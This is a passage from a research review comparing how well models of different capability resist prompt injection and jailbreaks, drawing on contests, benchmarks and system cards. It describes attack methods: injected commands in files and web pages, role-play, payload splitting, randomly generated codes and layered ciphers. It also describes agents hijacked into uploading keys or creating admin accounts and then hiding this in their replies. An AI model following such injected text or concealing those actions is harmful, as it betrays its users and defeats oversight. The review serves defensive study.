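This moves h to match h_D along the role direction and leaves everything else as it was. At the tested layers up to layer 16, out of 28, the edit never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18, 20 and 22, it changed the choice in 82%, 96% and 98% of cases. Replacing everything except the role component changed the choice in no more than 7% of cases. In an easier version of the probe test, the probe was already perfect at layer 4. The role of a command can thus be read from the activations many layers before an edit along the same direction strongly affects the model's choice of action.

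This experiment differs from a real attack because both requests in each pair came from the user. It shows that the edit affects the model's choice, but Yu and colleagues note that it doesn't establish how the model uses the role direction without the edit. On injected tasks from AgentDojo's workplace-chat environment, pushing activations away from the role direction lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. A different direction, calculated by comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones in the same environment, lowered it to 21.2%. Directions learned from one source of text, such as tool outputs, worked poorly on another, such as stored memories. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed direction gave no protection against adaptive attacks.

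So a larger model could become better at distinguishing instructions from data without becoming much better at resisting injection. The same paper includes a comparison of model sizes on 480 simple injection prompts:

| Model | Ordinary tasks done correctly | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 47.0% |
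| Qwen 2.5 14B, quantised | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The rate rises overall up to 7B and then falls. The rise from 3B to 7B is about three standard errors, treating the prompts as independent, and is probably real. The fall from 7B to 14B is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. The researchers also quantised the 14B model, storing its weights with less precision to fit it on their hardware, which might have changed its behaviour. The difference between families is much clearer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are about the same size and did equally well on the ordinary tasks, but attacks succeeded far less often on the Llama model. Yu and colleagues suggest differences in training and chat format as possible causes.

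Theoretical results that favour larger models don't settle how size affects resistance to prompt injection. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) derives a bound under which the data shift a simplified transformer can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. But that transformer learns a regression from examples in the prompt, which contains no planted instructions to obey or ignore.

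### Giving the same model longer to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and developers can adjust the length of this reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave o1-preview and o1-mini different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks.

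In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. The attacks included long lists of examples showing the wrong behaviour, and an automated attacker that could revise its approach over 25 tries. When the strength of the example-list attack was held fixed, its success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. In a test closer to indirect injection, the model received a factual question and a web page containing both the answer and planted instructions to output a certain word. More reasoning reduced the attack success rate to zero in most settings.

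Attack success didn't always decline steadily. With very little reasoning, o1-mini often failed to multiply its answer by 7 even when the attack pushed it to, so attack success rose at first and fell only once the model reasoned for longer. The same incompetence protects weak agents in AgentDojo and *WASP*, but here it appears within one model.

Forty human testers also tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. A successful jailbreak took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages at the three levels in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8, so resistance didn't increase steadily with more reasoning.

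Zaremba and colleagues report several exceptions. When an automated attacker could freely reword a harmful request, it usually succeeded within a few tries, regardless of how long the model reasoned. It often found a wording so innocuous that answering arguably broke no rule, and longer reasoning doesn't make an ambiguous rule clear. Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. A "think less" attack made o1-mini easier to fool by shortening its reasoning, though it worked less well on o1-preview. At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

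The researchers list four conditions for a model to respond safely. The model must separate its input into parts, a rule must exist for treating those parts, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule to the case at hand. The researchers present their results as evidence only about the last condition.

### Does the benefit hold for other models?

Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran a similar comparison on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut off a model's reasoning at the budget and prompted it for a final answer, or prompted it to continue if it stopped early. In the injection test, models received a main instruction and data containing an unrelated second instruction. Robustness was the share of second instructions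 that the model ignored.

The benefit of longer reasoning held up when models were judged by their final answers. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Longer reasoning also made most models better at protecting secrets in their prompts, but it barely changed how often they refused harmful requests.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues looked only at the reasoning. They checked whether it contained text that an attacker would want, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B against injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as the budget grew. They explain the decline with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of being the unwanted text, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

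1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

For example, if p is 0.0001, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. But the bound holds only if the risk stays above p at every step, and once a model has rejected an instruction, its chance of writing the unwanted text might be close to zero.

The researchers note that the reversal matters less for prompt injection than it first appears, because the attacker usually wants to change the final answer. It matters more for secrets, which a visible chain of reasoning can leak even if the answer doesn't. It could also matter for agents that call tools while they reason, since a call may have consequences before the model reaches its answer. The researchers tested this with models that couldn't actually call tools, so they told them to write simulated calls in their reasoning. The robustness of Phi-4-reason fell from 100% with 100 tokens to about 87% with 8,000.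 The perfect score at 100 tokens may be another case of safety through incompetence, since the model had little room to make any call, good or bad.

The results from DistractionIF are harder to reconcile with these gains. Turning on thinking lowered the pass rates of the dense Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters, and raised those of all three mixture-of-experts models. Su and colleagues think that smaller models use the extra reasoning to dwell on the stray remarks, while larger ones can use it to filter them out, but they say they can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. Total size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The smallest mixture-of-experts model improved even though it has about 30 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest dense model, and uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

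The family of models doesn't explain the conflict either, since Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models. A difference in the prompts is a more likely reason. Wu and colleagues explicitly told the models not to follow any other instructions in the data. They credit the improvement mainly to this rule, because longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply it. OpenAI's maths prompts contained a similar rule. DistractionIF marks off the reference text, but its main instructions describe only the task. Without a stated rule, reasoning about what the user wants may lead a model to follow an instruction in the reference text. The comparisons also differed, since Wu and colleagues compared short reasoning with long reasoning, while Su and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning.

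A rule in the prompt also helps little if an attack stops the model from interpreting its input properly. OpenAI tested its vision model on images whose pixels other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the largest amount of reasoning shown for that test reduced the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. They propose that reasoning adds more robustness when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input.

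To test this, the researchers compared three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA with no, moderate and extensive adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered images. Each image contained written text, and the attacker used the model's gradients to adjust the pixels so that the model would repeat that text. The researchers then added a prompt telling the model to describe only the other parts of the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the attacker's output. After 300 steps of the attack, the added prompt raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 in the version with extensive adversarial training, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 in the version with moderate training. In the version with none, the prompt didn't help and the attack succeeded.

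McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the length of reasoning in a larger model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B. On the images altered to fool Bard, longer reasoning added little robustness to the original model but much more after they retrained its image encoder on altered images.

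## Are the most capable current models harder to hijack?

In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran for the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 recent models, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. Participants hijacked every model at least once. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### A contest in which the attack had to stay hidden

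Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary user task. The agent used tools in 18 of them, for example to handle email or control a home, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots in eight. The attacker could fill one slot in something the agent would read, such as a message, a configuration file or an advertisement. The attacker could also see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to be made to take. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the success rates they measured as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

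Attacks had to stay hidden, so in most scenarios a program checked for the harmful action and a language model scored the agent's final reply. Users tend to read that reply and not the long log of tool calls behind it, so they are more likely to miss an attack that the reply doesn't reveal.

The concealment rule also affects the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives its 8.5% attack success rate. Among the Claude models, the share of replies that passed was 24% for Opus 4.5, 37% for Sonnet 4.5 and 42% for Haiku 4.5. Dividing each model's attack success rate by this share suggests that they took the harmful action in roughly 2.1%, 2.7% and 3.1% of attempts. So Haiku 4.5 took it about one and a half times as often as Opus 4.5, although its attack success rate was 2.6 times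 as high (1.3% against 0.5%). Much of Opus 4.5's lead came from replies that revealed the attack. These estimates are rough because nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.

The more capable Claude models still resisted attacks better, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted them better than the less capable Nova 1 Premier. Across all 13 models, though, GPQA Diamond scores correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from those figures, runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so capability could be strongly protective or mildly harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded on 8.5% of attempts against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

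The GPQA scores came from outside the contest, which ran most of the models with thinking switched off, so a published score may overstate how capable a model was when people attacked it. Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 ran with thinking on, which makes the models harder to compare. Uneven effort by the attackers is a less likely explanation for the ranking, because the site hid the models' names and most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers.

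### Attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first worked on.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% on a second run | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
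| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit something more fundamental in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks also work on weaker models. But the same asymmetry would appear if attacks differed only in strength. Suppose an attack succeeds whenever its strength exceeds the model's resistance. Every attack that works on the most resistant model would then work on all the others, but few of the attacks that work on a weak model would work on the most resistant one. If 8.5% of attempts succeed against one model and 0.5% against another, about 6% of the attacks that work on the first would work on the second.

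On this simple account, the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 should have worked on other models 100% of the time, but they worked only 44–81% of the time. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, since a model doesn't always respond to the same attack in the same way, and many attacks failed when repeated on the model they had originally beaten. The percentages are also imprecise because the comparison included only 44 attacks on Opus 4.5. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they otherwise would.

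A family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, is better evidence of a shared weakness. The attacks presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the injected text seemed to come from someone in charge.

Attackers can download Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, and practise on it. But none of the attacks selected from those that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model.

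### When the injection looks like part of the job

The contest's best models came from Anthropic and OpenAI. A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), found large differences among OpenAI's models, with the more capable one doing worse. *INFUSE* tested 19 models as agents that could run any shell command in an isolated container. The agents had 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in files, file names, configuration and terminal output. The attacks tried to make the agent do things such as upload a private key or create an administrator account.

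For each run, GPT-4o mini judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions, and a program checked for concrete results such as a changed credential. The same two methods measured completion of the user's tasks.

| Model | Tasks done without attack (judge / program) | Attack success (judge) | Attack success (program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% / 21.2% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% / 62.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
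| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% / 62.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.5% / 37.5% | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% / 52.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% / 57.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

Attacks succeeded against GPT-5 about three times as often as against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Nguyen and colleagues read the records of its runs and found that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a prerequisite of the user's task and carried it out along with the requested work. It completed 94.3% of its tasks under attack, slightly more than without an attack. This resembles the over-interpretation that Su and colleagues proposed for larger Qwen3 models, which act on stray notes in a text. Software projects have many real prerequisites, and a good engineer follows the setup file. An agent that has learned to do the same needs some other way to notice when a step doesn't serve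 the user.

Incompetence explains part of GPT-5-Nano's low attack success rate, but probably not all of it. Dividing each model's attack success rate by the share of ordinary tasks it completed gives 0.13 for GPT-5-Nano and 0.28 for GPT-5 using the judge's figures, or 0.26 and 0.41 using the program's. GPT-5 is still more vulnerable either way, though by a smaller margin.

The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 is cleaner because they did equally well on the ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded less than half as often on GPT-5.4 according to the judge, but only about a quarter less often according to the program. The judge tended to miss hijackings when compared with human reviewers, so the program's smaller difference deserves at least as much weight.

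Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in the benchmark, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading that figure as robustness. The evidence for robustness is stronger for Claude Haiku 4.5, but its completion of the user's tasks, as scored by the judge, fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack.

Attack success had a weak negative correlation with MMLU-Pro scores (r = −0.28), in a comparison that seems to have left out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. INFUSE's own task scores cover more of the strongest models. Across the 18 models with scores for ordinary tasks, the correlation between those scores and attack success, calculated from the published table, is r = 0.07 with the judge's figures and r = 0.53 with the program's. The likely reason for the difference is that the program, unlike the judge, counts an attack as failed when the model tries to carry it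 out but bungles it. In AgentDojo, which also checks outcomes by program, the correlation was about 0.73.

### Three tests of GPT-5.6

Tests can rank models in opposite orders, even when the models come from the same family and year. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model, gave results for all three on a new Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks were chosen because they worked on many models.

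OpenAI ran its own test with GPT-Red, an AI system it had trained to find attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the method, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the results.

| Test of indirect injection | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan: at least one success within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
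| OpenAI: average success of an attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |

The first row is the rate at which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, and the second is the average success rate of single attempts. This difference explains most of the gap between them. On Gray Swan's benchmark, single attempts on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to OpenAI's 3.77%.

It could also account for some of the reversal. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual rate was 20%, so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios. With clustering, the model that is safer on average per attempt can be less safe over 15 attempts. Suppose one model always fails in three scenarios out of 100 and never in the others, while a second has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt in any scenario. The first fails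 more often per attempt, 3% against 2%, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds in 3% of scenarios against the first model and about 26% against the second.

Gray Swan's attacks came from people in red-teaming contests, while OpenAI's came from GPT-Red, whose earlier attacks OpenAI had used to improve GPT-5.6's defences, according to TechRepublic. That training may have brought all three versions to a similarly low rate against GPT-Red without helping them equally against unfamiliar attacks. The differences in OpenAI's test are also small. Distinguishing a 3.77% rate from a 2.94% rate with 95% confidence requires about 3,600 independent attempts on each version, and more if many attempts share a scenario.

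Safeguards outside the models might have widened the gap on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic notes that other companies' models ran on those companies' public services, which may include extra protection. OpenAI's card describes new classifiers that check Sol's and Terra's answers for unsafe content in sensitive domains, and doesn't list Luna among the models that have them. If those classifiers stopped some of the attacks, the gap between Luna and the other two would overstate the difference between the underlying models.

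OpenAI's third test used known attacks delivered through search results and function calls. Terra scored best, at 0.946 on a scale where 1 is perfect, followed by Sol at 0.910 and Luna at 0.897. GPT-5.1 had scored 0.423 and GPT-5.4 0.697, so the improvement between generations was much larger than the differences between the versions of GPT-5.6. Gray Swan's result is the best evidence that the flagship resists unfamiliar attacks better than the cheaper versions, because it shows large gaps between them and OpenAI didn't write the attacks. The result comes from a card published by a competitor whose own models did best.

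### One model in several settings

A model that resists nearly every attack in one kind of work can fail often in another. According to SuperAlign's summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded when the model was coding. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded about 18% of the time with a single attempt and nearly 80% of the time with 200 attempts. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt rate was still above 50%.

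In the contest, too, attacks succeeded least often in coding scenarios, at 2.5% overall, compared with 3.1% for graphical interfaces and 4.8% for other tools. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and think these may have looked more like the models' safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable in graphical interfaces, where 16.2% of attempts against it succeeded.

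Anthropic's card for Opus 5 compares four models in three settings. In the figures below, the models could think before acting, and Anthropic had switched off its protections against prompt injection.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
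| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 at least as capable overall as Opus 5. Mythos 5 was about as resistant as the much cheaper Sonnet 5 in coding and more resistant in graphical interfaces, but attacks in the browser succeeded on it about 30 times as often. Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and far more resistant in all three settings. So the order the contest found among the Claude 4.5 models doesn't always hold within the family, though newer models have mostly improved on older ones of the same tier.

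The strength of the attack can matter more than any of this. The 0.5% success rate against Opus 4.5 in the contest counts all participants' failed attempts. Another Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, used very strong attacks. A single attempt succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100.

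Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, shows how the attacker's training changed results on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded on 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5 after training on those scenarios against earlier Claude models. A version of Shade with longer and more varied training succeeded on 90.9%. Sonnet 5 again did better, with 19.5% of attempts succeeding.

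These later tests did not always measure the model named in the results. When a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk, Anthropic's service may pass the request to the older Opus 4.8. The stronger Shade succeeded on 56.9% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, but none of those successes came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, since the classifier may have left it the easier ones. The 56.9% figure is still a fair measure of what the attacker could achieve against this configuration, because users get whichever model answers.

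The September card also repeats Gray Swan's benchmark with more attacks and scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate within 15 attempts, at 1.0%. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8%, which reflects the new test conditions more than the model. The best result from another company was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. Most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. All of these results predate Anthropic's current model, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced in November.

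Comparing companies from their own documents is harder still. In a review of earlier system cards, VentureBeat found that Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection without giving absolute success rates for each setting, and that OpenAI didn't separate its results by setting in the GPT-5.2 card either.

### Does thinking first help?

Dziemian and colleagues reran the contest's attacks on Kimi K2 with and without thinking. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. With 2,449 attacks per version, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The test was also slightly biased against the thinking version, because some of the attacks had been selected because they beat it in the contest, which didn't include the other version. However, the two versions may also differ in training.

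Anthropic's results on whether thinking makes models harder to hijack are mixed. In graphical interfaces, thinking reduced attack success on Opus 5 from 3.57% to 0.18% and on Sonnet 5 from 4.86% to 2.25%. Against the stronger coding attacker, it reduced the rate on Sonnet 5 from 40.3% to 19.5%. But in the browser, the rate on Opus 4.8 was higher with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). The July card had shown almost no benefit from thinking for Opus 5. Gray Swan later explained this for its coding and graphical-interface tests, where it found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking.

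### Training models to rank instructions by source

Much of the variation in how easily equally capable models are hijacked probably comes from how developers train them to handle conflicting instructions. OpenAI uses what it calls an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user and text returned by a tool shouldn't override either. In training, the model sees examples in which messages of different rank conflict, and it learns to prefer answers that respect the ranking. If a web page contains a command that conflicts with the user's request, for instance, the model should answer as if the command weren't there.

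SecAlign, one of the defences that Hermon and colleagues studied, teaches a similar preference with pairs of answers. Let x be an input that contains the user's request and an injected one. Let y₊ be an answer to the user's request and y₋ an answer to the injected one. Training then minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model may depart from its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer the user and less likely to answer the attacker.

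This kind of training doesn't guarantee resistance to people who keep trying new attacks. The contest included Meta's SecAlign-70B, which Dziemian and colleagues group with the open-weight models, and they describe that group as generally less robust than the other models.

Developers can also use an automated attacker to find new attacks as the model improves. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for attacks that made models violate higher-ranking instructions, then trained GPT-5.6 on the attacks it found. One class of attack puts fake reasoning into the input, which the model may mistake for its own. This class had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified in the contest. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests it worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on Sol.

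Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the system message, compared with 3.77% of the indirect ones. The tests used different scenarios, so the gap may partly reflect differences in difficulty. Indirect injection is also harder for an instruction hierarchy to handle. A coding agent has to read a project's files to learn which commands build it, so it can't ignore every instruction that comes from a tool. It has to work out which ones serve the user's request, and GPT-5 often got this wrong in INFUSE.

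A model that learns to ignore injected commands may also omit them when it should process them as content. If developers create the preferred answer y₊ from a copy of the text without the injected command, training rewards the model for leaving that command out. This could explain why, in the study by Hermon and colleagues, a model with SecAlign often dropped planted commands that it was supposed to translate. A shop that relied on such a translation could miss a customer's request for a refund.

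## Which attacks need a capable target?

Some jailbreaks work only if the target model can do something difficult, such as reading a coded message or learning from hundreds of examples. A model that can't do it is safe from that attack, just as weak agents in AgentDojo were safe from attacks with many steps. Similarly, instructions written inside an image work only if the model can read them. When a model improves, an attack that used to fail can start to work, even if the model's safety training is as good as before.

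### Abilities that safety training doesn't cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work on models with safety training. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a role-play attack gives the model detailed instructions for playing a character who never refuses.

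Their other reason is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns from a much wider variety of text in pretraining than in safety training, so it may understand a request in some unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 attacks on three models, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. They read each reply and marked it as an answer, a refusal or unclear. Replies where the model hadn't understood the request counted as unclear. The table compares an attack that put the request into a common text encoding with a popular role-play attack.

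| Model | Encoded request: answered | Encoded request: refused | Encoded request: unclear | Role-play: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% | 75% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't handle even a harmless encoded request, so it answered few of the harmful ones because it couldn't decode them. GPT-4 and Claude could decode them and answered about a third of the harmful requests.

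But GPT-3.5 Turbo was not safer overall. The role-play attack worked better on it than on GPT-4, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model. The study therefore shows that a more capable model can be vulnerable to different attacks, but not that it is easier to jailbreak. The role-play attack's 0% success rate on Claude probably reflects targeted training, since Claude refused even a harmless request presented in the same way.

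Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't solve either problem. Competing objectives come from the training process, which rewards a model for staying close to its pretrained behaviour as well as for being safe. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because safety training has to cover every new ability. They conclude that models need "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter can't flag a harmful request that it can't decode. Capable models can also help to design attacks, as GPT-4 did for some of those in the study, so the attacker's capability matters too.

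### Text that works like a program

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier study of OpenAI's service, where the filters were weaker than the models they protected. The paper observes that a model that follows instructions well can do much of what a computer program does, such as storing text under a name, joining pieces of text, carrying out steps in order and choosing between alternatives. An attacker can use these abilities to split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and have the model put them together.

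The researchers tested 25 scenarios, including hate speech, phishing and scams. In 13 of them, a plain request got through all of OpenAI's safeguards. The splitting attack worked in 11 of the other 12, the 92% success rate they report. After OpenAI updated its models, many of the specific prompts stopped working, but modified versions still worked.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence of how often the splitting attack works on weaker and stronger models, which Kang and colleagues did not compare. An automated version got GPT-4 to answer 34% of requests and Claude v1.3 to answer 59%. It didn't work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Wei and colleagues think that model couldn't follow such complex inputs.

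Capability also affects how useful the result is to the attacker. People rated how convincing scam emails from several models were, on a scale of one to five. ChatGPT's first emails averaged 4.4, and those from the original GPT-3 averaged 1.7.

Kang and colleagues also suggest that input filtering has a basic limit, citing the theorem that no general method can predict what every program will do without running it. But the theorem covers arbitrary programs, and their attack prompts contained only a few simple steps. A filter that can follow those steps could assemble the request and check it, so whether filtering works here depends more on the filter's ability than on the theorem.

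### Codes taught in the prompt

Bijection learning works only if the target model is good at in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from the prompt without any change to its weights. The prompt teaches the model a bijection, a one-to-one mapping from letters to other symbols, and then gives it a harmful request in that code. The attacker translates the reply. Because a developer can add a well-known encoding to a model's safety training, Huang, Li and Tang generated new codes at random in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024). They tested models that are now several generations old.

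The attack worked best with codes of intermediate difficulty. Models tended to recognise and refuse requests written in very easy codes, and they produced nonsense when the codes were very hard. The most effective difficulty generally rose with the model's capability, except on Google's Gemini models, where easier codes kept working better.

Huang and colleagues also claim that the attack breaks more capable models more severely. Their main results, on 320 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench, give this claim little support:

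| Model | Attack success rate | Tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest rate, but Claude 3 Opus has a lower rate than Haiku, the small model of the same generation. GPT-4o has a lower rate than GPT-4o mini, even though the attacker had more tries against GPT-4o. These gaps are also small. If we treat the results as independent samples, Sonnet and Haiku differ by about 1.5 standard errors and the two GPT models by about 1.3, so either difference could be chance.

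On a second set of 50 requests, the attack succeeded 92% to 94% of the time on each of the three Claude models, 88% on GPT-4o mini and 66% on GPT-4o. The gap between the GPT models is much clearer here and goes against the claim, although GPT-4o mini faced more tries (47, compared with 39 for GPT-4o).

The results may underestimate how vulnerable the strongest models were, because the researchers ran their larger searches for effective settings only on cheaper models. In a separate comparison that gave every model six tries, they report that the more capable model in each family had the higher peak success rate. But that comparison used only 35 requests, so one request changes the rate by almost three percentage points.

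The claim is more convincing if "severely" refers to the quality of the answers. The more capable models also scored higher on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, while using the codes that worked best against them, so their harmful answers would probably be better informed.

Huang and colleagues attribute their results to "computational overload" rather than mismatched generalisation. They think translating the code takes up capacity that the model needs for other tasks, including recognising harm. MMLU scores fell as the codes became harder, which fits this explanation. But harder codes are also less like anything in safety training, so mismatched generalisation could produce much the same results.

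The researchers also tested safety-capability parity by having another model screen everything that went into and out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without screening, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of requests. Screening by GPT-4o mini reduced this by nine percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku reduced it almost to zero, but only by blocking nearly everything, including 96% of harmless requests. A second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal in capability to the target, blocked no harmless requests but reduced the attack's success by only ten points, perhaps because it had the same weakness as the model it was protecting.

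### One cipher on top of another

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest evidence that an attack can require a capable target, in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*. They tested four models on 50 harmful requests, first with single ciphers and then with two layered ciphers. To each request, they also added a sentence nudging the model to answer. The first column of results gives the success rate with that sentence and no cipher. The second gives the success rate for an easy cipher that each model decoded at least 82% of the time.

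| Model | No cipher | Easy cipher | Most effective layered cipher | Layered requests decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | 78% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 66% | 32% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 54% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 88% | 46% | 0% |

Adding a second layer nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-4o but lowered it on the other three models, which could rarely decode the result. Those three still gave some unsafe replies, and Handa and colleagues think the models may have understood parts of the request. The automated judge labelled replies only as safe or unsafe, so it might also have counted harmful text that didn't answer the hidden request.

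Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the most vulnerable to the easy cipher, in large part because it already answered 66% of the requests without it. The cipher added 22 percentage points to that rate, compared with 40 for GPT-4o. Handa and colleagues note that when two models decode a cipher about equally well, the larger one tends to be safer. Greater capability therefore made GPT-4o more vulnerable mainly to ciphers that the other models couldn't read.

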